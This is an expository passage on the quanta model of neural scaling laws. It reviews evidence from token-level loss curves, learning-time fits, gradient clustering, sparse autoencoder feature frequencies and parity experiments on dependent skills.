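In the parity experiments, every example belongs to a known task, and the loss on each task stays level and then drops. Text isn't labeled by task, so the nearest observable counterpart is a single token in its context, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". If a language model learns separate skills, its loss on at least some tokens should fall abruptly when it learns the skill needed to predict them.

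### Token losses in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues looked for such drops in seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens of held-out text.

In the simplest version of the quanta model, every token has one of two losses, *b* before the network learns the relevant quantum and *a* afterwards. A histogram of token losses would then have two peaks, and larger models would have more tokens in the lower one. The real histogram does not have two peaks. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and their share grows with model size, but they add little to the average loss. Most of the average comes from tokens that the model gave a probability between about 1/30 and 1/1,000, which is a loss of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats).

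This is weaker evidence against quanta than it may seem. Losses after learning vary because some tokens are hard to predict even with the right skill. Losses before learning also vary, because a network that can only guess does better on common words than on rare ones. The histogram therefore rules out the assumption that a and b each have the same value for all tokens, but the exponent does not depend on that assumption.

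Comparing the same token's loss across the seven models is more informative. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret a sharp drop as a sign that the prediction is monogenic, meaning it depends on a single quantum, and gradual improvement as a sign that it is polygenic, meaning several quanta each contribute a little. The terms come from genetics, where a single gene causes cystic fibrosis but many genes influence height.

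The sharp drops that Michaud and colleagues show are extreme examples. Each model is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before, so a loss that seems to drop suddenly from one model to the next may have fallen gradually at the sizes in between. They had only one training run at each size, and the loss on a single token varies between runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting weights and often the order of its data. If chance made one curve in 10,000 look like a clean step, 10 million tokens would include about 1,000 such curves. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp drops could be noise and that several runs at each size would allow a better test.

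### Sudden scores and gradual losses

Michaud and colleagues also concede that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps. They cite *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argues that the suddenness of many abilities results from how researchers score them. A scoring rule might, for example, count a ten-token answer as correct only if all ten tokens are right.

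| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 74% |

The loss improves the most between the first two rows, where the score barely changes. A researcher who plots only the score would see an ability appear suddenly.

Some jumps remain even with a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability of the right answer and the squared error of the probabilities. Like accuracy, both measures began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic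 script among the tasks that still show jumps. It also questions Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion for deciding that a jump is absent. The criterion does not count scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models of increasing size as emergent.

All-or-nothing scores can also be appropriate, since a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what a score shows about mastery of a task.

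This dispute has only a limited bearing on the quanta model, which is about the loss on individual tokens. That loss has no pass/fail threshold, so scoring cannot explain a sudden drop in it. Plotting probability instead of loss can still make a steady fall in loss look like a long plateau followed by a jump, even though probability is continuous. As the loss on a token falls from 7 nats to 3, the probability of the right token rises only from 0.1 to 5 percent.

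### Can gradual curves count against quanta?

If most predictions are polygenic (dependent on several quanta), as Michaud and colleagues suggest, the quanta model is compatible with gradual improvement on a token. But enough small steps can match any falling curve, so no single token could refute the hypothesis. On benchmarks, they attribute steady improvement on a task to quanta that lie far apart in the quanta sequence, and sudden improvement to one quantum or several close together. The model also fits both of these outcomes, unless someone can determine in advance which quanta a task needs.

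Whether language models learn in steps can be tested on groups of tokens. A quantum that helps with many predictions should lower the loss on all of them at the same point in training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits each change in loss into contributions from different directions of movement in the network's weights, then groups examples whose losses changed together. For both arithmetic and English text, some groups show interpretable breakthroughs that are hidden in the average loss.

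Repeated training runs provide another test. If a skill is all or nothing, networks barely large enough to learn it should fall into two groups, with few in between, whereas a skill that networks can have in any amount should give results spread around a single middle value. But a prediction that draws equally on ten independent all-or-nothing skills would also produce a single cluster, so this test works only when one skill matters much more than the rest.

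The hypothesis that some skills are discrete is testable. The stronger claim that everything a network learns is discrete is very hard to refute, because learning that looks gradual can always be attributed to smaller steps. The explanation of power-law scaling doesn't depend on the stronger claim, since the exponent stays almost the same if each skill is learned gradually.

### Learning times in more than a hundred runs

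Seven model sizes are too few to show the shape of a token's learning curve. Wang and colleagues had much more evidence. They trained models on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and varied one resource at a time.

| Resource varied | Models | Training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 3 |
| Data | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
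| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens | 60 |

Some of the networks were mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so Wang and colleagues measured model size by computation per token. To measure how loss scales with data and with model size, they tuned the training settings and used the best loss at each scale.

They considered three explanations for the power law. It could come from the training process as a whole, for example from the optimiser or from noise. The loss on each token could itself fall as a power law. Or different tokens could have their main drop at different times. To distinguish these, they fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the loss on each token i:

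loss_i(x) ≈ final_i + Δ_i·[1 − σ(λ_i·(x − t_i))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the resource, final_i is the level after the drop, Δ_i is the size of the drop and λ_i is its sharpness. The midpoint t_i is the token's learning time. The middle 80 percent of the drop spans 4.4/λ_i along the axis. Δ_i can be negative, so the curve can also describe a token that the model forgets.

The average of the fitted curves closely matched the measured average loss. The learning times had a heavy-tailed distribution close to a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later.

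Wang and colleagues then tested whether the learning times alone could reproduce the slope of the loss curve. The slope of each fitted sigmoid is a pulse, close to zero except around t_i, with a total area of Δ_i. They replaced all the individual pulses with a single average pulse g, placed a copy at each learning time and averaged the copies:

−dL/dx ≈ average of g(x − t_i) over all tokens

The result closely matched the measured slope for all three resources. It also held for a much smaller network of 19 million parameters with different data mixtures and tokenizers, which divide text into tokens. For that network, R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.955 and 0.988. They take this as evidence that the timing of the drops matters much more than the form of the drops.

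### How much the fitting guarantees

Part of this agreement is automatic. If the fitted curves are close to the measured ones, their average has to be close to the average loss, whatever formula produced them. The real test is whether a shared pulse can replace the individual ones. When the pulses are narrow compared with the range over which the distribution of learning times changes, their exact shape hardly matters, and the slope at x is approximately

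(density of learning times at x) × (average drop of the tokens learned there)

The shared pulse then works if the average drop in loss is about the same size for tokens learned early and late. This finding resembles the quanta model's assumption that the reduction in loss per use does not depend on a quantum's rank.

If the drops in loss are all equal, though, a power-law loss curve requires a power-law distribution of learning times. That distribution is another description of the loss curve, so it needs an explanation just as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that it comes from the structure of language, in which complex patterns are more numerous than simple ones but each is rarer and takes longer to learn.

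The reconstruction also works without a power law. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The average loss fell in a nearly straight line, and the learning times reproduced its slope just as well. The reconstruction worked again when most of the expressions were short. A good reconstruction therefore supports the division into learning times and pulses but is not evidence for a long tail.

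A good sigmoid fit does not show that learning is abrupt, because a sigmoid can fit a slow decline as easily as a step. Only the fitted sharpness distinguishes the two. Within a limited range, a very wide sigmoid looks like a straight line, and a sigmoid whose midpoint lies well before the range looks like exponential decay, because 1 − σ(z) approaches e^(−z) when z is large. Wang and colleagues use example curves to reject the idea that each token's loss follows its own power law. A stronger test would fit both a sigmoid and a power law to every token's loss and compare their predictions at points left out of the fit.

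The formula also makes the pulses look alike, since they can differ only in height and width. Two pulses have a cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical shapes) even if one is twice as wide as the other. But the average pulse for each of seven kinds of text, from web pages to code, had a similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, which does suggest similar widths.

Wang and colleagues report that pulses were also very similar for tokens learned early and late. This is hard to reconcile with the solvable parity model of Nam and colleagues, in which a skill learned ten times later also takes ten times as long to go from 5 to 95 percent. If the pulses have a constant width, something other than the rarity of a skill determines how long its drop lasts.

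### Learning times and frequencies

The quanta model also predicts that learning times follow a power law, with the share of tokens still unlearned falling with the exponent α_S. Testing this requires measuring use frequencies separately, because any theory that gives the same loss curve with equal drops would predict the same learning times.

Wang and colleagues compared when the model learned each token with how often that token occurs. On average, the model learned common tokens earlier, and this trend held across all frequencies with only small fluctuations. It learned tokens later if predicting them needed a longer context. It learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, and tokens from code last.

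*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) also finds that word frequency matters a great deal. Three simple heuristics, including word frequency, explained up to 98 percent of the variation in models' word-level behaviour across more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of training. The pattern was much the same for three architectures and for models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These heuristics therefore describe much of what a model does with individual words without reference to discrete skills.

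But a token's frequency is not the same as how often a skill is used. The same token can require different skills. To predict "7" after "24/", a model only has to know a common phrase, while after "3 + 4 =" it has to add. One skill can also help predict many different tokens. If a thousand tokens have the same learning time, the model may have learned one widely used skill or a thousand separate facts. The distribution of learning times therefore does not determine n, the number of quanta learned.

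Difficulty also affects learning time. In the arithmetic experiment, all ten lengths were equally common, yet the transformer learned shorter expressions before longer ones. If each length were a separate quantum with the same use frequency, the quanta model would predict that the transformer learns them all at about the same time. Longer expressions may instead build on skills from shorter ones.

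The order was much the same when short expressions were far more common than long ones. For the 5,955 test examples whose drops Wang and colleagues could locate in both runs, the correlation between their positions in the two orders was 0.87. The second mixture favoured expressions that were already easy, so this result doesn't show that frequency is unimportant. A mixture of mostly long expressions would better test whether frequency can override difficulty.

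### Choosing data by learning time

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to speed up training. They trained a model with 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text. They ranked the text samples by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then restarted training from step 2,000, giving more weight to the highest-ranked samples and less to the lowest. Validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

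In a second experiment, they kept adjusting the mixture during training to favour the samples whose loss they expected to fall most. This made training about 1.12 times as fast. They predicted the fall by fitting a smooth power law to each sample's loss. A sample contains many tokens, so its loss can fall smoothly even if the loss on each token drops in a step. The speedup is therefore compatible with learning in steps, but it is not evidence for it.

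The gains were much larger in the arithmetic task. Wang and colleagues resumed training at three stages and moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had learned long ago to examples it was about to learn. This made the model reach a target loss 2.3 times as fast at the earliest stage and 5.6 times as fast at the latest. The typical drop was no sharper than before, but more examples had their drop early. Examples far beyond the model's current stage were of little use. When the researchers replaced the answers to some of these with wrong ones, the loss on the test examples hardly changed over the next 10,000 steps.

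These experiments are good evidence that learning times measured in one run contain useful information about another run. They should work whenever different texts become learnable at different stages, whether the learning is sudden or gradual.

### Repeated runs

Michaud and colleagues did not have repeated training runs. Such runs can separate real steps from random noise, which would not recur in the same way each time. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the loss on a million unseen tokens across five runs. The loss on individual tokens often changed suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run. Wang and colleagues likewise show example tokens whose losses fell at nearly the same time in three runs.

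Some of the sudden changes that Chang and colleagues found were increases in loss. The quantization model does not account for these increases, because a network in the model never loses a quantum. Chang and colleagues also found that language models learn frequent tokens earlier and are less likely to forget them.

Michaud and colleagues suggested checking whether the loss on a token, averaged over seeds, declines smoothly. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a smooth average can hide real steps. They trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks and the average accuracy both grew gradually. The two groups remained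 when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so the accuracy measure had not created them.

They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and trained each resulting copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10 percent of the mixture was MMLU, some copies learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer and others did not, and the copies' losses on the questions also fell into two groups. The distribution of pretraining loss across copies had a single peak. The quanta model would predict this, since thousands of skills contribute to that loss and the differences between copies in individual skills average out.

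This is the best evidence against the view that all sudden abilities come from scoring. It is less direct evidence about ordinary pretraining, because the addition test used longer numbers than the training data and the Qwen experiment started from a model that already had most of its knowledge.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten ordinary pretraining runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints at most 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run. A slow, steady fall in loss could not make the probability jump so quickly.

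The jump came at different steps in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, which recovered most of the improvement. They see their results as support for the quanta model, and the copying experiment does identify a specific internal change behind a sudden ability. But they tested only a few simple tasks, on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

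They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells of the previous row. The longer the rows, the longer the loss stayed on its plateau, although the rule was the same. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned quickly when they steered its attention towards the right cells. Here too, learning time depended on how hard a pattern was to find as well as how often it was useful.

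If chance affects when a network learns a skill, the quanta sequence is only a typical order of learning. That would not change the exponent if chance mattered equally for common and rare skills, but it may matter more for rare ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five runs for each of the same Pythia sizes. The runs became very similar in the first 256 steps, while learning overall word frequencies, and then diverged as they started to use context. After about 2,000 steps, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest did not.

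By the end of training, the runs' predictions agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they differed more than before training, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities. These models are therefore least consistent in what they learn about the long tail, on which the quanta model's exponent depends.

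## Finding skills inside a language model and counting their use

Learning times show when a model learned to predict a token but not which skill it learned. To identify the skills, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by which parts of a trained model seemed to predict them, treated each group as a quantum and counted its tokens. If the group sizes followed a power law with the right slope, they would be more direct evidence than a loss curve for the quantization model's assumption about how often each quantum is used.

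### Quanta discovery from gradients

The method relies on the gradient of the loss on a single token. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. If a weight has no influence on the prediction, its entry is zero.

The gradients for two predictions should therefore have large entries for the same weights if the predictions rely on the same module, but not if they rely on different ones. Suppose a network has four weights, and the gradients for tokens A, B and C are (3, 4, 0, 0), (6, 8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2). The gradients for A and B point in the same direction, and the gradient for C is perpendicular to both, so the network probably predicts A and B with a shared module that it doesn't use for C.

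The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose tokens on which the model's loss is below 0.1 nats, so that it gives the right token a probability of at least 90 percent. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it. Michaud and colleagues also expected well-predicted tokens to be monogenic (dependent on a single quantum) more often than others.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and scale it to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The researchers left out the weights that encode the vocabulary, partly because their gradients may reflect the words involved more than the computation.
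3. Measure the angle θ between every pair of gradients and convert it to a similarity, 1 − θ/π. This is 1 for identical directions, 1/2 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
4. Apply spectral clustering, an algorithm that treats the similarities as links of varying strength and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The researcher chooses the number of groups in advance.

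Similar gradients are only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism. A gradient also depends on the correct next token, because backpropagation starts from the error at the output. Two predictions of the same token can therefore have similar gradients even if the model arrives at them in different ways. Separate skills may also share weights, which makes their gradients overlap.

### What the clusters contain

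Michaud and colleagues applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. They sorted 10,000 tokens of held-out text into 400 clusters. Comparing the roughly 50 million pairs of tokens took a few hours on one graphics processor.

Many of the clusters had a recognisable theme. In one, the model continues a numbered sequence, so the predicted numbers differ but follow the same rule. In another, it predicts a line break at the point where earlier lines in the document ended. In most clusters, the model always predicts the same token, but when the researchers read the examples, they usually found that the predictions also shared a reason.

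They repeated the procedure on a model with 33 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Some clusters were trivial, such as predicting "time" after "Once upon a". Others reflected a broader pattern, such as predicting a comma after an opening phrase like "One day", or predicting a noun the story had mentioned earlier.

These examples show that gradients contain information about what a model is doing, but not that its knowledge comes in discrete units. Spectral clustering assigns every token to exactly one group and returns the number of groups the researcher chooses, here 400, whether or not the knowledge is discrete.

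### The slope of the cluster sizes

The Pythia models' parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that use frequencies fall with rank k as k^(−1.083). If cluster sizes reflect use frequencies, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

The plot depends on the number of clusters, which had no obvious correct value. Michaud and colleagues therefore drew a curve for each of many cluster counts and measured the slope of the upper envelope, the line that runs along the top of the curves. The slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and so considered the result compatible with the prediction.

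The exponent α is the slope's absolute value minus one. An uncertainty of 0.2 is small for the slope but more than twice the predicted α of 0.083. The table shows what different slopes would mean for the loss.

| Slope | α and α_N | α_D | Growth in parameters that halves the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.04 (measured, less 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.04 | about 34 million times |
| −1.08 (predicted) | 0.083 | 0.077 | about 4,200 times |
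| −1.24 (measured) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 18 times |
| −1.44 (measured, plus 0.2) | 0.44 | 0.31 | 4.8 times |

This range includes both the parameter exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported and the 0.348 from the re-estimate of the Chinchilla study, so we can't use the measurement to choose between them. It is evidence against a much lighter tail, such as α = 1, which would give a slope of −2.

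The sample is also small for a tail this heavy. If α were 0.083 and there were infinitely many quanta, 10,000 random tokens would include about five that use the 100th quantum and, on average, less than one that uses the 1,000th. If the model had learned only the first thousand quanta and every sampled token used one of those, the counts would be about 12 for the 100th and 1 for the 1,000th. The slope was therefore measured over a range where the theory predicts clusters of a dozen tokens or fewer. Michaud and colleagues say that more samples and more clusters could sharpen the measurement, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a million tokens would require 10,000 times as many comparisons.

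### Calibration on a task with a known answer

Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the task frequencies. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on 500 tasks with α = 0.4, then clustered 10,000 samples that it predicted almost perfectly. Gradients from the same task were on average more similar than gradients from different tasks. The slope of the cluster sizes should have been −1.4, but the method gave about −1.1.

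Someone who knew only the measured slope would conclude that α was 0.1 instead of 0.4. Under the quanta model, they would then expect halving the excess loss to take about 1,000 times as many parameters, when it actually takes 5.7 times as many. The method failed even though each parity sample depends on exactly one skill, which is the method's main assumption.

The estimated uncertainty of 0.2 comes from a separate simulation, in which random clouds of points represented the gradients of 1,000 tasks. The researchers adjusted the number of dimensions and the amount of noise until the curves resembled those from the language model, including the sag and the sudden drop at the end. They then tested eight true slopes between −0.8 and −1.5. The slope of the envelope was clearly correlated with the true slope, but was off by about 0.2. The error was larger for the real parity network, at 0.3.

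The method estimated too shallow a slope for parity, but its slope for language was steeper than predicted. If it flattened both slopes by the same amount, the true language slope would be −1.54 and α would be 0.54, more than six times the predicted value. This is not a better estimate, because there is no good reason to assume that the bias is the same in both cases. But the calibration gives no reason to think that correcting for bias would bring the language result closer to the theory.

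### What the sample leaves out

The choice of tokens may also have changed the slope. The sample includes only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which contribute almost nothing to the average loss. A skill that lowers the loss on a hard token from 7 nats to 4 cannot appear in it. A cluster's size therefore depends on how often the skill is used and on the share of those uses that lead to a nearly certain prediction. If that share is smaller for rarer skills, cluster sizes will fall faster than use frequencies. A decline in the share of about 30 percent for each tenfold increase in rank would turn a slope of −1.08 into −1.24.

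Michaud and colleagues also excluded tokens that the model could have predicted by copying. They dropped a token if it completed a three-token sequence that had already appeared in the same context. Such tokens are common, and the method had trouble grouping them. Removing one very common skill would hardly affect the slope between ranks 100 and 1,000. But the filter also removes repeated phrases that the model could have predicted without copying, so it may shrink some clusters more than others.

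Using a single tiny model is also a limitation. The model has presumably learned only the more common quanta, but the scaling law for larger models depends on the quanta it hasn't learned.

The method also assigns each token to one skill, although the researchers suspect that most tokens depend on several. If a prediction uses both grammar and a fact about geography, its cluster may represent the combination. Combinations of skills may not have the same frequency distribution as individual skills.

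Two later methods relax this last assumption. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) splits each gradient into a few shared directions, so one example can contribute to several groups. The method recovers recognisable types of task from a dataset used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The paper leaves sets of more than 1,000 directions to future work. Kangaslahti and colleagues also let a token belong to several groups, one for each direction of movement in the weights. One direction separated appositives, such as "the capital" in "Paris, the capital, …", from similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. When the loss on one group fell, the loss on the other tended to rise, a trade-off that the quanta model does not include.

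### Counting features in activations

Most recent work on countable units uses sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rebuild a language model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, from a long list of candidate features called latents. Only a few latents may be active on any one token, and researchers can easily count the tokens on which each one is active.

Several papers have plotted these frequencies by rank. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) examined latents from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. A Zipf curve fitted their frequencies very well between ranks 100 and 20,000, but the rarest latents were active less often than the curve predicts. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) found a similar shortfall for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google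 model. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) measured the frequencies of latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.

| Units counted | Slope | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clusters, smallest Pythia model | −1.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 latents, Ayonrinde | about −1.0 | about 0 |
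| Gemma 2 2B latents, Peter and Søgaard | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | −0.57 | −0.43 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath interpret their slopes as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define feature frequencies as proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so the slope is −(1+α) and α would be negative. A negative α is impossible with infinitely many features, because the frequencies would add up to infinity, and their sum is the average number of features active on a token. Slopes this shallow can therefore hold only over a limited range.

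These are real frequency distributions, but they depend heavily on the autoencoder. In both studies of Gemma models, the slope was shallower for autoencoders with more latents. If the latents corresponded one to one to a fixed set of features, adding latents should mostly extend the ranked list without changing the slope of its earlier part.

The correspondence fails for several reasons. One latent may take over some of the cases that belong to a more general one, or may represent a combination of features. An autoencoder can also use many latents for one feature that varies continuously, such as a position on a circle, because covering it more finely keeps reducing the error. In a simulation by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, the most common feature varied in this way, and an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They doubt that real autoencoders behave this badly.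 When their artificial features also varied in intensity, the autoencoder stopped adding latents after about two per dimension. They leave the question open because nobody knows the true feature frequencies.

Even with a perfect list of features, an active latent would show that the model represents something, but not that this improves the prediction. Peter and Søgaard found that ranking latents by their mean squared activation gave better reconstructions than ranking them by how often they were active, so frequency is an imperfect measure of importance even within an autoencoder.

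### Splitting the weights

A quantum is a piece of computation, so the network's weights may be a better place to look for it than the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that splits weights into simple parts and showed that it recovers the known parts of small artificial networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers, where the method found a two-step circuit for copying. According to that paper, the correct parts are difficult to establish even in toy transformers.

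In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply a stronger version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. A second network estimates which subcomponents each prediction needs. Removing any combination of the others should then leave the output unchanged, and the training procedure searches for the combinations whose removal would change it most.

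The model used 9,972 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 at each token position. One pair, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The decomposition is approximate. With just the subcomponents judged necessary, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training compute.

The number of subcomponents is not the number of skills. One skill may require several subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs in some decompositions that one subcomponent served two unrelated computations. A typical prediction depends on about 205 subcomponents, which would be far from the monogenic case if each were a quantum.

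The method makes it possible to count how often each subcomponent is necessary. The published averages, such as 45 per position in the first layer and 92 in the last, are not enough to work out how steeply use falls with rank. Any slope would also need careful interpretation, because the method's training procedure penalises frequent use to encourage subcomponents that do several jobs to split. None of this work on weights seems to have reported a frequency distribution that could be used to test the quanta model.

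The compute needed to decompose a whole model is another obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large component. This gives reproducible circuits with less compute, but it doesn't give a complete list of the model's skills.

### Following skills through training

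*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* comes closest to the original aim of listing quanta and measuring their use. It trains a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six". It uses gradients from throughout training, not just from the finished model. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the gradient for one prediction and the gradient for the full training set. A large positive product means that training is improving that prediction at that point.

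They then looked for groups of predictions that improved at the same times, and allowed a prediction to belong to several groups. They added groups until the next one would explain less than 3 percent of the original variation, which gave 13 candidate quanta. A model built from these quanta, with about a third as many parameters as the transformer, chose the same next word as the transformer in 84.7 percent of cases.

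The share of predictions in a group estimates how often the model uses the corresponding quantum. In a more detailed version with 22 groups, those that the transformer learned later tended to be less common, as the quanta model predicts. The procedure did not impose this order, but it did assume that each prediction either uses a quantum or does not. The number of quanta also depends on where the researchers stop adding groups.

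The paper tests the link between frequencies and loss only on artificial parity tasks, where the researchers set α. On those tasks, the fitted parameter exponents were within 6 percent of α, and the data exponents were within 27 percent of α/(1+α). The number-naming experiment yields too few groups to estimate a slope reliably, and the researchers have not yet applied the method to natural language.

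## Skills that depend on other skills

The quanta model treats skills as independent. In Michaud and colleagues' account, a network learns quanta in order of decreasing use frequency, so it never learns a skill after a rarer one. But some skills build on others. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is an invoice total, which a model can predict only by multiplying price and quantity, and that one token in a million comes from a plain multiplication table. Based on frequency alone, the model should learn the totals about 100 times sooner than the tables. But if it needs to know facts such as 7 × 8 = 56 to work out a total, and can learn them only from the tables, it can't learn the totals until it has learned the tables.

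Multiplication is at least as common as invoice totals under the quantization model's definition, because every total uses it. But knowing single-digit products doesn't lower a network's loss on totals until it can also do the rest of the calculation. Early in training, learning the products lowers the loss only on multiplication tables. A prerequisite can therefore be used in many examples even though few of them help the network learn it.

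Some definitions of a prerequisite skill are stricter than others. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model acquires a higher-level skill only after it has learned all the skills beneath it. *Skill-Mix* (2023) quotes a weaker definition by Chen and co-authors, in which a prerequisite is a skill that reduces the training needed to learn another. Under this definition, a model could still learn the later skill without the prerequisite, but it would need more training.

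### What waiting does to the exponent

Suppose a network has had enough data or training to learn the n most common skills, but some of them require a prerequisite beyond rank n. The excess loss then includes the loss on predictions that need these blocked skills, as well as the usual contribution of about n^(−α) from skills beyond rank n. The effect on the exponent depends on how rare the prerequisites are.

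| Prerequisites | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| At most c times the rank of the skill that needs them | n^(−α), larger by a factor of at most c^α |
| At rank k^γ for the k-th skill, with γ above 1 | n^(−α/γ) |
| Beyond rank n for a share n^(−β) of skills, common and rare alike | whichever of n^(−α) and n^(−β) falls more slowly |

With α = 0.083, if prerequisites are up to ten times further down the list than the skills that require them, the excess loss rises by at most 21 percent and the exponent does not change. If the k-th skill requires the one at rank k², the exponent halves, and halving the excess loss takes about 18 million times as many skills instead of 4,200 times as many. Dependence therefore changes the scaling law only if common skills often require much rarer ones.

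### Tasks that networks cannot learn alone

In the original multitask parity benchmark, exactly one control bit is on. *On the creation of narrow AI*, by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, lets several be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits used by the selected subtasks. They chose four subtasks, each with four relevant bits out of 64, and a composite task that combines all four and so uses 16 bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

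When 40 networks trained on equal shares of the four subtasks and the composite task, 27 learned the composite task within two billion samples, typically needing fewer than 200 million. When the networks trained on the composite task alone, none of the 40 learned it within two billion samples, although they saw five times as many composite examples. If only frequency mattered, training on the composite task alone would have worked better.

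A likely explanation is that the networks compute the four small parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. They still did better than the networks that saw no subtasks, so layering can't be the whole explanation.

*Physics of Skill Learning* describes a network trained on three equally frequent tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits. The network began to improve on the four-bit task just after it had mastered the other two. As a control, the researchers replaced the four-bit task with the parity of four unrelated bits, and the network learned it much later. The two four-bit tasks were equally hard on their own, so the smaller parities must have helped.

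Skills that build on each other can also be hard to separate in the weights. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three subtasks and their combination. They then removed the neurons that mattered least for one combination, as many as they could while still being able to restore it with 1,000 steps of further training. Often, they could partly restore the other combination too. The overlap varied a lot with the random starting weights, and in some networks the removal eliminated the other combination. Penalising whole groups of weights in additional training made the tasks easier to separate. Such overlap casts doubt on the assumption, used to derive α_N, that each quantum has its own fixed number of parameters.

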